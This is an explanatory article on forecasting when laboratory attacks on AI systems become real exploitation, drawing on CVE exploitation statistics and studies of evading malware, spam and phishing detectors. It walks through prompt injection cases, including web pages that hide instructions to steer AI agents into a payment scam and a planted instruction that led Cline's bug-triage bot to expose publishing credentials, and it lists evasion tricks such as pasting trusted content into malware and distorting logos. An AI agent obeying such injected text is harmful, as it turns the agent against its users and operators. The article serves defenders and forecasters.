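# Forecasting when laboratory attacks on AI become real-world exploitation

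## What counts as a laboratory attack and what counts as real exploitation

Forecasting the exploitation of AI systems means estimating when, if ever, people who intend harm will use an attack that researchers have already shown to work. The targets are machine learning systems, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. They include spam filters, malware scanners, face-recognition gates, chatbots and, more recently, agents that browse the web and run commands for their users. In a laboratory demonstration, or proof of concept, researchers with no intent to harm show that an attack works. In exploitation in the wild, someone uses an attack against a system in real use, without permission and for their own ends.

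The number of laboratory demonstrations has so far been a poor guide to real exploitation. The most studied attack is the adversarial example, an input altered to make a model misread it. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of papers on the subject, which had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found only a few recorded accounts of security failures in the wild, and in those the attackers had mostly guessed. The gradient shows how each small change to an input shifts the model's output, and is the standard tool for making adversarial examples. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeated their remark that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using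 gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Other kinds of exploitation have happened with little delay. Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist tweets in 2016 with no research paper to guide them, and criminals often use ordinary software flaws within days of disclosure.

### Five stages between a paper and a crime wave

Much of the confusion comes from the word "real", which writers apply to quite different events. It helps to separate five stages.

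1. Shown in a laboratory. Researchers make the attack work on a model under their own control. A stock example is a picture of a cat, slightly altered, that a classifier labels as guacamole. Carlini, in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls this "not a real threat", though he thinks it points to something fundamental about the models.
2. Shown against a deployed product. The antivirus product Cylance carried a list of trusted content to prevent false alarms. Researchers extracted the list and pasted pieces of it into malicious files, which the product then passed as harmless. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), class the case as a disclosure to the vendor, without confirmed criminal use.
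3. Attempted by a real attacker. Prompt injection is text that a language model should read as data but obeys as an instruction; it is indirect when it sits in a page, email or file that the model reads. The security firm Zscaler found two campaigns that hid such text in web pages to steer AI agents, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported. One page posed as software documentation to run a payment scam. Planting the text is an attempt whether or not any agent obeys.
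4. Succeeded with harm. Fraudsters in China stole photographs of other people, animated them with deepfake software and passed a tax office's face-recognition check. By Raff and colleagues' account they obtained $77 million through false invoices.
5. Used routinely by many attackers. Spammers change the wording or pictures of a message, or the behaviour of their accounts, to get past filters. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the pattern at Facebook.

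The time between two stages is a lag, and a lag has no meaning until one says which two.

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, uses a coarser scale in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attack techniques against AI. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) define a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise (an attack staged to test defences) or on a realistic AI system, and "realized" if a hostile party has used it in a real incident. Cunningham (2026), of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lists a filter for these levels in the catalogue. The scale is useful, but "realized" covers failed attempts, resource-intensive successes and routine use, which can be years apart.

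Definitions also change the count. Raff and colleagues reserve "real-world" for events outside academia in which somebody intended harm. Of eight well-known cases, most of them from ATLAS's own list of case studies, they classified six as academic exercises or disclosures to the owner of the system. The other two were the tax fraud and Google's 2011 complaint that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results, which Microsoft denied. Raff and colleagues left Tay out because people did the work by hand. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, count Tay among the attacks that hostile parties have carried out, along with the poisoning of the malware service VirusTotal and the evasion of face recognition at the Chinese payments company Ant Group. Tay also counts as exploitation under the definition given above, which depends on who used the attack and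 why, not on whether an algorithm found it. An earlier catalogue is too broad by that definition. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) introduced a list of techniques as "grounded in real attacks", but the test for entry was that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted them as effective against production systems, which is stage 2.

### What a demonstration proves and what it leaves open

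Catherine Olsson, posting as catherio (2019), drew the basic distinction in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*. An unsolved research problem is something nobody knows how to do, such as building a classifier that small changes never fool. A real-world threat model describes a particular attacker who wants something from a particular system. Adversarial examples are clearly an unsolved research problem, and Olsson thought them highly worth studying, but found most of the stated reasons for worry "overly literal". They do establish that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on its classifier never making an obvious mistake. The discussion around the forum version, which has the same title, includes the suggestion that researchers know the difference well but write about threats because they think reviewers expect it.

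If this is right, the count of nearly 14,000 papers reflects researchers' interest in the problem and is little guide to criminals' interest. The content of the literature supports this conclusion. Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on attacks and defences at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and found that 63% concerned computer vision and 80% ran their experiments on standard benchmark data.

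A threat model sets out an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. Laboratory studies tend to assume a generous amount of knowledge. In a "white-box" attack the attacker knows everything about the model, while in a "black-box" attack they know only what the model returns. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compared the six most studied attacks with how 271 people in industry work with AI. Each threat model matched at least one person's situation, but research often assumed access that attackers seldom get.

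Even a realistic attack on a model may fail against the system around it. The model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The system also includes whatever prepares the input, the rules and other models that run alongside, and the people who act on the result. In some intrusion detectors, for example, traffic that matches a known signature never reaches the model. Researchers attacked the spam classifier of Proofpoint, an email-security company, by building a copy of it from scores that the product left in email headers. They found messages that fooled the copy, then used them to fool the original. Raff and colleagues still rate the risk as low, because the researchers did not attack the other parts of the detection system. The wider system can also help an attacker. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that an attacker may prefer to go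 around the model instead of using adversarial examples. The lack of a gradient does not make a model safe either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, but otherwise follows much the same strategy.

Real exploitation also requires that someone gain from the attack. Researchers have printed a pattern that hinders face recognition when worn on a hat. Raff and colleagues object that a person who wants to pass unnoticed is unlikely to wear a conspicuous sticker on the forehead, and that a guard could crop it out of the picture. Attackers often have an easier way to reach the same goal, and they will then take it even if the laboratory attack works.

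Attacks may also happen without anyone noticing. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, none of whom reported monitoring their models for adversarial attacks, and they suspect that the public record undercounts attacks for this reason. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the participants came from a freelancing platform, and many built sales forecasts or product recommendations, which few criminals would bother to attack. Companies that sell spam filters or malware scanners watch more closely. Even so, the date given for an attack is usually the date on which somebody looked. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, rightly describes hidden text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer as its "first observed case", since the first use may be older.

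### Why the date matters

Defending too early wastes money and lowers accuracy. Raff and colleagues show this with a simple calculation. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy a company gives up by training a robust model, which adversarial examples do not easily fool. Suppose that every attack beats the ordinary model, that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, and that all errors are equally harmful. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p*, and the robust model's is 1 − *A* + *z*. The two rates are equal when *z* = *Ap*. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the robust model makes fewer errors only if it gives up less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. This limit does not account for the computation needed for robust training, which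 can be 100 to 1,000 times as much as for ordinary training.

While nobody attacks, *p* is zero and the whole sacrifice is wasted. But if a successful attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary error, the same arithmetic justifies nearly the same sacrifice when one input in 10,000 is an attack. So a defender needs to know roughly when *p* will stop being negligible, and showing that the attack is possible does not help with that.

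Early alarms can also make later warnings less credible. In January 2021, The Next Web called the response to adversarial attacks lackluster and noted that the US government's National Vulnerability Database had no entry on them among more than 145,000 records. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed surveys from 2020 to 2022 and were surprised by how little practitioners' views had changed despite repeated warnings. The warnings may have dulled the response, though nobody has shown that they did.

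Late warnings leave systems exposed, and prompt injection shows how little time there can be to give one. In April 2026 Google reported that malicious injections in a large public archive of web pages had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The injections were crude, and Google concluded that attackers were not yet using researchers' better methods at scale. In February 2026 an unknown actor reportedly planted an instruction for the AI bot that sorted bug reports at Cline, which makes a coding tool. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, this created a way to reach the company's publishing credentials, and on February 17 the actor released an unauthorised version of the tool that installed a separate AI agent on users' machines. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reported about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. The two findings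 are compatible because Google searched web pages, while the instruction at Cline was in the title of a bug report.

Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected.

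### From a vague question to one that can be settled

"Will AI attacks become real?" can't be answered because, depending on how it is read, almost any event could satisfy it, or none could. Adding a number and a date doesn't fix this unless the events are also defined and counted. Microsoft quotes the research firm Gartner as predicting in October 2019 that through 2022 "30% of all AI cyberattacks" would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial samples. No one can check that figure without a definition of "AI cyberattack" and a count of all such attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the prediction as 30% of cyberattacks, without the "AI", which is a far stronger claim.

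A question that can be settled names the attack class (a family of attacks with one mechanism), the stage, the target, the date and the source that decides. For example:

> By 31 December 2027, will the AI Incident Database list a 2027 incident in which someone used indirect prompt injection against a company's deployed AI agent to steal at least $1 million, and the company or a court confirmed the loss?

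This question asks about stage 4. The threshold matters because the Cline incident would already settle a question about any unauthorised software, and forecasters would still disagree about whether it was harm, since Cline described the added agent as non-malicious. A question about attempts would be too easy, because there can be thousands of attempts and very few successes. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections, some of which only asked AI systems to leave the content alone. In the paper's separate tests on 13 models, compliance reached 8% at most, and that was among smaller models reading plain text.

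The choice of source deserves as much thought as the threshold. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A known exploited vulnerability, or KEV, is a CVE for which there is evidence of exploitation in the wild. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the firm VulnCheck keep separate KEV lists. An entry on either list provides clear confirmation of exploitation and a clear date. But a CVE normally describes a flaw in a particular product, so an attack class such as adversarial examples can work against thousands of products without appearing in the catalogue. Microsoft dated the first CVE for a machine-learning component in a commercial system to 2020, about sixteen years after academics began warning of the risk. An attack's absence from a KEV list may therefore mean only that nobody filed an entry.

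Once the question is fixed, a forecaster can look for a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred among comparable past cases. Raff and colleagues chose their eight cases largely because somebody had already called them real, so those cases cannot provide one. A usable base rate requires a list of attacks compiled before anyone knew which ones criminals would adopt, and the CVE catalogue comes closest to that.

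## Software vulnerabilities: how many are exploited and how soon

The CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities is large enough for statistics. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported in mid-November that the catalogue had already gained more than 100,000 entries that year. Yet published estimates of how many vulnerabilities attackers exploit, and how soon, differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly because each author counted different things.

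### From discovery to exploitation

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend, such as reading a patient database or running commands on the machine. In the textbook sequence, somebody discovers the mistake and reports it to the vendor. The vendor acknowledges the report, writes a patch and discloses the flaw, and a CVE entry appears. Then somebody publishes exploit code, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and attackers adapt it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) records separate dates for these events because their order varies in practice. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls a flaw a zero-day if it is exploited before a public patch is available. An n-day is a publicly disclosed flaw that has a patch, but attackers can still use it against anyone who has not installed the patch.

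Patches help attackers as well as defenders, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed. Kenna's *The Flaw of Averages in Averaging Flaws* found that exploit code came out before the patch for a quarter of the flaws in its sample, and that publication picked up around the day of the patch. Cyentia's *Kenna Prioritization to Prediction v7* (2026), which reissues an older study, reports that exploitation came 98 days earlier on average when the code was out before the patch. The study claims to have ruled out every other explanation, which is a strong claim for observational data, because researchers may publish code early for the same flaws that attackers would have wanted anyway. Ready-made code clearly appeals to criminals, though. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* describes leaked chat logs in which members of the BlackBasta ransomware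 gang discussed 65 CVEs, 54 of which were already known exploited vulnerabilities.

Most software vulnerabilities never have public exploit code. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) studied 75,807 CVEs and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them, or 4.2%. According to the summary by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, the median time to publication of the code was 2 days, but the mean was 91 days because a minority of the code appeared much later. Most statistics about exploitation are skewed in this way, which an "average" alone doesn't show.

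Attackers sometimes exploit a vulnerability before it is publicly disclosed. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched security records from 11 million computers for such attacks. They found 18 vulnerabilities exploited this way, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy recount, and the attacks had run for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000-fold. In terms of the five stages, a few attackers had reached stage 4 many months before disclosure, and stage 5 began when many more joined them afterward. The two stages therefore need separate "time to exploit" figures.

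### Why 1.4% is not a probability

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 CVEs for which VulnCheck first had evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, which it calls known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). That was 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of new CVEs grew by 45% over the same interval, so the ratio of new KEVs to new CVEs fell to 1.4%. The ratio had peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

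It is tempting to read this as a 1.4% chance that attackers will exploit a given new CVE. But the 495 KEVs are not a subset of the half-year's new CVEs. The full edition, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), sorts them by the age of the CVE when evidence of exploitation appeared:

| Age of the CVE | KEVs, first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet published, or under 1 day | 116 | 23.4% |
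| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 31.5% |
| 1 to 4 years | 93 | 18.8% |
| Over 4 years | 55 | 11.1% |

So at least 148 of the 495 had been in the catalogue for over a year. Because a period's KEVs can include vulnerabilities published before it, dividing them by the period's CVEs doesn't give the share of those CVEs that are exploited. A surge in new CVEs would lower the ratio without making any vulnerability less likely to be exploited, and something like this has happened to the CVE catalogue since 2023.

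Estimating the probability of exploitation requires following the same CVEs from publication. The ratio implies about 35,000 new CVEs in the half-year (495 divided by 0.014). Garrity found that roughly 200 CVEs from the period reached VulnCheck's list within 31 days of publication. The chance of known exploitation within a month was therefore about 200/35,000, or 0.6%. This estimate is slightly low, because evidence of exploitation often surfaces late and CVEs published in late June had barely had 31 days to reach the list.

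The chance of exploitation is higher over a longer period, but not by as much as one might expect. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found evidence of exploitation for 3,690 CVEs in a collection of 418,263 records, or 0.9%. *Methodology*, the guide to Zero Day Clock, a website that charts the speed of exploitation, puts the share at about 1.5%. Both figures are minimums, particularly for older flaws, because hardly anyone kept lists of exploited vulnerabilities before 2021.

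Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026, gives an even lower count. According to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, Google saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or one in 431. That was 141 vulnerabilities in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August.

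Google's 0.23% is a cohort figure, like the 0.6%, but its window is uneven because a January flaw had eight months to be exploited and an August flaw had a few weeks at most. The larger difference is in who was watching for exploitation. A third of VulnCheck's new KEVs were in content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins, and firms that specialise in WordPress supplied much of the evidence. In March 2026, *Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026) compared the sizes of the main lists. CISA had 1,536 entries, the European Union's database 1,547, VulnCheck 4,621 and VulnDB, a commercial database, 6,810. Jericho works on VulnDB and is hardly neutral about which list is best, but the choice of list alone can change a base rate by a factor of four.

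KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to CISA's list between January and 27 November, 45% more than the 224 it gives for 2025. Whether "exploitation is rising" still depends on the choice of list and denominator. The number of exploited flaws is up on all three counts, but the share of new flaws that attackers exploit has probably fallen.

### Flaws that AI finds, and flaws in AI products

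Some of the many new CVEs come from AI systems that search code for mistakes. Garrity checked 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery against VulnCheck's list and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. He concluded that attackers exploit AI-found vulnerabilities at roughly the same rate as vulnerabilities overall.

Garrity's two percentages are not quite comparable. The 1.3% is a true proportion of a fixed group of flaws, while the 1.4% is the ratio of KEVs to CVEs. A better comparison is with ordinary CVEs that have been public for the same length of time. The nearest available figure is lower, at 0.6% in the first month, but the AI-found flaws had been public for varying lengths of time, many of them for more than a month. With only 14 cases, the true rate could also plausibly be anywhere between about 0.7% and 2.2%. The data are consistent with Garrity's conclusion,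 but also with a rate twice as high as normal.

There is some reason to expect a higher rate. In Google's data, as Markovic reported, half of the flaws that AI probably discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributed this largely to researchers pointing their tools at infrastructure and at the boundaries that guard privileged access. An AI research agent found one such flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

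AI products have also become targets. Garrity identified 28 KEVs in tools for building models, running agents and automating work, about 6% of the half-year's total. VulnCheck saw attackers exploit 10 of the 28 on its "canaries", which are real but deliberately vulnerable machines that record attacks. Attackers who exploited Langflow, a tool for assembling AI agents, stole credentials, installed cryptocurrency-mining software and tried to move to other machines. According to Markovic, Google tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software from January 2025 to August 2026, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026.

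Many of these vulnerabilities are ordinary software flaws in AI products. A server that accepts commands from unauthenticated users is vulnerable whether or not it runs a language model, and criminals already know how to exploit it. Such cases count as real-world exploitation of AI systems, but they are not evidence that criminals have started using adversarial examples. Software flaws and attacks on the model can overlap when an agent can run code, because a prompt injection may trigger the flaw.

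### Why the headline times disagree

Estimates of speed vary even more than estimates of frequency. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated the mean time to exploit at −7 days for 2025. Mandiant's figure was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Flashpoint gives an average of 44 days for 2025, and Garrity gives a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. The security firm Tenable reports a mean of 42 days and a median of 5 from the same data. The longest of these estimates is Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's median of 298 days.

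| Source | Days | Flaws included | Clock starts at | Kind of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher (Mandiant) | −7 | Exploited flaws that Google and Mandiant tracked in 2025 | Patch | Mean |
| Tenable | 5 and 42 | Flaws on Tenable's own list of exploited vulnerabilities | Disclosure | Median and mean |
| Flashpoint | 44 | Exploited flaws that Flashpoint tracked, 2025 | Disclosure | Mean |
| Garrity (VulnCheck) | 80 | CVEs of any age with first evidence of exploitation in early 2026 | CVE publication | Median |
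| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | 298 | 2,389 flaws whose first exploitation evidence came after disclosure | Disclosure | Median |

The estimates differ partly because they measure from different events. Mandiant measures from the patch, so every zero-day contributes a negative number, sometimes a large one. VulnCheck measures from publication of the CVE, which may come before or after the patch, so its share of KEVs exploited on or before publication day, 23.43% (28.93% in 2025), is not the share that were zero-days by Google's definition.

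Which vulnerabilities a source counts matters at least as much. Mandiant investigates break-ins at organisations, where spies and ransomware gangs use new flaws in firewalls and remote-access devices. VulnCheck's list also includes a 2019 plugin flaw that somebody first tried to exploit in 2026, and such cases lengthen the typical time to exploitation.

A single outlier can also distort a mean. Suppose that attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it. The mean is −7 days, although the patch came first for nine of the ten flaws. Kutscher takes the reported −7 to mean that exploitation routinely precedes the patch, which the mean alone cannot establish. Other Google figures do support him. Markovic reports an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025. Over eight months, the 2026 rate gives about 88 zero-days among the 141 exploited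 flaws. The same averages imply that the other exploited flaws, the n-days, rose from about 31 in all of 2025 to about 53 in eight months of 2026. Google attributed most of the growth to n-days and suggested that attackers may be using AI to turn patches into exploits.

The fall in VulnCheck's median from 120 to 80 days seems to overstate how much exploitation has sped up. The median dropped mainly because old flaws made up less of the total, as one would expect when the supply of new flaws grows so fast. VulnCheck's report has a second breakdown by age, of 884 KEVs, apparently for the whole of 2025. In that group, 38% of the flaws reached the list by their thirty-first day, compared with 39% in the first half of 2026. Between the two periods, the share over a year old fell from 36% to 30%, and the share between one month and one year old rose from 26% to 32%.

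The 298-day median in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's study has a different weakness, which they document. Of the 3,756 exploitation dates in their data, 2,401 are the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and 875 are the first detection by a sensor. Catalogues sometimes list flaws in batches. CISA entered 287 on 3 November 2021, the day its list opened, although some of the attacks were years old. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy set such days aside, but an ordinary listing can also be late. In an early version of the measurement, one data collector recorded the publication of exploit code as exploitation, which put wrong dates on 40% of the cases. Correcting this cut the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86.

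All of these times cover only the flaws known to have been exploited, which are about 1% of the total. If *π* is the share of CVEs that attackers ever exploit, and *G*(*t*) is the share of those that they exploit within *t* days, the chance that attackers exploit a new CVE within *t* days is *π* × *G*(*t*). Time to exploit describes only *G*. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the security firm Rapid7's figure for the third quarter of 2026. With a *π* of 1%, that figure would mean a new CVE has a 0.7% chance of being exploited in its first week.

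In November 2026, more than 100 CVEs appeared for OpenEMR, a free medical records system. VulnCheck, which had published many of them, put vulnerable copies of the software online as canaries to detect attacks. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reported attacks on five of the flaws within 24 hours of their CVE assignment and on six within about three weeks. The great majority of the new flaws had no recorded attack, even though the canaries were available to attackers. None of the new flaws were on CISA's list, so a forecast that relied on it would have counted no exploitation.

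### Why recent years always look faster

Right truncation biases any comparison between years, because the data include all the slow cases from earlier years but lack those from recent years, which have not happened yet. To see how strong this bias can be, suppose that attackers never change their behavior and that every 1 July vendors disclose nine flaws that attackers will eventually exploit. In each year's group, exploitation comes −60, −30, 10, 20, 200, 400, 600, 820 and 1,190 days after disclosure. An analyst collects the data on 31 December 2026.

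| Year of disclosure | Days elapsed | Exploited flaws known so far | Mean time | Median time | Share exploited before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,279 | 9 | 350 | 200 | 22% |
| 2024 | 913 | 8 | 245 | 110 | 25% |
| 2025 | 548 | 6 | 90 | 15 | 33% |
| 2026 | 183 | 4 | −15 | −10 | 50% |

The mean falls by a year between 2023 and 2026, although attackers are exactly as fast in both years. StackHawk (2026), a security vendor, concedes that recent figures are too low for this reason, but argues that the bias can only pull a number towards zero, not below it. The invented data are a counterexample, because removing the slow cases can take both the mean and the median below zero if some flaws are zero-days.

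The real series have much the same shape. Zero Day Clock groups exploited flaws by the year in their CVE number and gives a median time to exploitation of 771 days for 2018, 68 for 2022, half a day for 2024 and zero for 2025 and 2026. The 2026 figure rests on 44 flaws, in a table audited in May 2026. The share of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure rises from 48% for 2024 to 54% for 2025. The number of such flaws falls, from about 298 to about 261, but the total falls faster, from 620 to 483, and the 2025 total will grow as slower cases come in. Flashpoint's yearly averages, which fall every year from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025, may have the same bias. Its article does not explain how it assigns flaws to years.

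A separate error makes exploitation in the early years look slower than it was. A flaw from 2018 could not enter CISA's list until November 2021, even if attacks began much earlier. To correct for this, the Zero Day Clock uses the date of public exploit code for some older flaws, which mixes the release of exploit code with actual exploitation. Jericho criticises this and adds that CVE records do not hold the true date of disclosure. One entry numbered 1999, for example, covers a flaw that became public in 1983. The Zero Day Clock also counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB had 89. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces a later version of the clock, in which the mean time to exploitation falls from 2.3 years for 2018 to about three hours for the partial 2026 cohort. It is projected to fall further to an hour and then a minute, but such projections extend the bias in the data along with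 the trend.

The solution is to give every cohort the same window. In the invented data, attackers exploit four flaws from each cohort within 31 days. Garrity's real counts are nearly as flat: 196 for 2024, 194 for 2025 and roughly 200 for the first half of 2026. On this evidence, the number of flaws that attackers exploit in the first month has barely changed, while the share of flaws exploited that early has fallen.

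However, Google's count of exploited flaws that it rates as high risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months of 2026, a fourfold increase in the monthly rate. Truncation can't explain this rise, because it only removes cases from the recent period. Either attackers are exploiting more of these flaws or Google is noticing more of them, but better detection alone probably can't account for such a large increase. The two sources are compatible if attackers have turned to more valuable targets while exploitation of the many plugin flaws has stayed the same.

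### Scoring each flaw

Some CVEs are more likely to be exploited than others, a difference that a base rate doesn't capture. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation of a given CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, publishes new scores daily. The security firm CrowdStrike describes the model as a boosted decision tree, a series of small trees that sort flaws by yes-or-no questions, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs include features of the flaw, such as whether an attack works over a network, and events since disclosure, such as exploit code appearing on the code-sharing site GitHub. The training data record which flaws EPSS's partners saw attackers exploit, and when.

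Unlike EPSS, the better-known CVSS score rates how bad a successful attack would be, on a scale from 0 to 10. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, gives the example of a possible remote-code-execution flaw with a severity of 9.8 and an EPSS score of 0.01. It notes that the vast majority of CVEs have less than a 1% chance of exploitation. *Expected Exploitability*, by Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2022), estimates the chance that somebody will develop a working exploit, whether or not anyone then uses it.

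Flaws with public exploit code are considerably more likely to be exploited. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, 36.4% of exploited flaws had a dated public exploit, while Householder and colleagues found public code for 4.2% of all CVEs. If the two samples were comparable, a flaw with public code would be roughly nine times (0.364/0.042) as likely as the average flaw to be exploited, so a base rate of 1% would become about 9%.

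This is too generous for forecasting, because exploit code is often published after attacks have begun. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, the median delay from disclosure is 610 days for the first published exploit and 298 days for the first evidence of exploitation. The 610-day figure is much longer than Householder's 2 days partly because Bonhomme and Dulaunoy draw on one exploit archive and some channel posts, so they miss the dates of code published earlier elsewhere. Some purported exploit code is also useless. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 purported exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, and *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that their most common reason for rejecting a GitHub repository was that it contained no exploit code. AI-written fakes now often appear after a prominent flaw is announced. A forecaster should count only code that somebody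 has run, and even then use a multiplier below nine.

A well-calibrated EPSS score should usually be low because exploitation is rare, so even accurate scores will be low for many flaws that attackers go on to exploit. Critics of EPSS point to these low scores, and researchers reported in 2025 that fewer than 20% of exploited CVEs had ever scored above 0.5. But if 1,000 flaws each score 0.02 and that score is exactly right, attackers will exploit about 20 of them in the next 30 days, even though none scored above 0.5. A flaw that never scores above 0.5 can also be more likely than not to be exploited eventually, because the risk accumulates over time. If its score stays at 0.02 and the months are independent, the chance of exploitation is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, within a year and about 70% within five years.

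This reply defends low scores in general, so it does not show that EPSS itself is useful. A model that gave every CVE the same base rate would also be calibrated, but it would not help anyone choose what to patch. A proper test would check whether about 2% of the flaws that score 0.02 are exploited in the next month, and whether exploited flaws tend to score higher than the rest. A team that patches only flaws scoring above 0.5 will still miss most of the flaws that matter, so the finding is a good argument against that threshold.

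EPSS is also trained only on exploitation that its partners' sensors detect. Cyentia's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* reports that low-scoring entries on CISA's list are more likely to be flaws that an attacker can use only with local access to the machine. Sensors that monitor network traffic would seldom detect such attacks. The score is a probability of *observed* exploitation, which for these flaws may be far less frequent than actual exploitation.

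### What carries over to attacks on AI

The software figures apply directly to conventional flaws in AI products, such as those in Langflow. A forecaster can start with roughly a 0.6% chance of known exploitation within a month for a new CVE of this kind, and raise it if working exploit code is public, the flaw can be exploited remotely, or many machines are exposed.

The low exploitation rate for single CVEs is no reason to expect that criminals will not exploit a whole class of attack, such as prompt injection or adversarial examples. Even if each flaw in a class had only a 0.6% chance of exploitation, a class with 500 independent flaws would have a 95% chance of at least one being exploited. Vendors can usually fix the single flaw behind a CVE, but they cannot patch a whole class. The closest software equivalent to prompt injection is the class of flaws called SQL injection, in which an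 attacker enters database commands into a form that expects ordinary text. Programmers have understood SQL injection for decades, yet it still turned up among the OpenEMR flaws in November 2026.

The timing of software exploitation does not transfer easily to attacks on AI either. A CVE has a publication date from which to count, and many flaws also have a patch, from which attackers can learn where the flaw is and that they have little time to exploit it. A paper on adversarial examples sets no such deadline, since the attack may work just as well in five years. It also seldom comes with exploit code that an attacker can use unchanged against thousands of machines running the same program. An attack on a spam filter or a face-recognition gate usually needs new work for each target, and whether anyone does that work depends on how much effort and money it takes and what the alternatives are.

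## Evading phishing and spam detectors, and the economics of choosing an attack

Criminals have been trying to get past spam and phishing filters for decades. A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or a shop to collect passwords. It earns nothing if a filter blocks it, so its maker has a direct reason to fool the filter. If criminals use adversarial examples anywhere, they are likely to use them against these filters.

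### A hundred phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then went through the logs of a security company's phishing detector, which judges web pages by their appearance. The detector combines the results of several image classifiers, each with one job, such as recognising a logo or finding a login form, into a score for how likely the page is to be phishing. Human analysts review pages with inconclusive scores.

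For July 2022 the logs held 9,174 inconclusive pages. Two of the researchers looked at the screenshots, asking of each whether it could be an adversarial example, and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. The other pages had confused the detector for unrelated reasons, such as a logo newer than its training data. The 100 candidates relied on these tricks, sometimes several to a page:

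| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images at once | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

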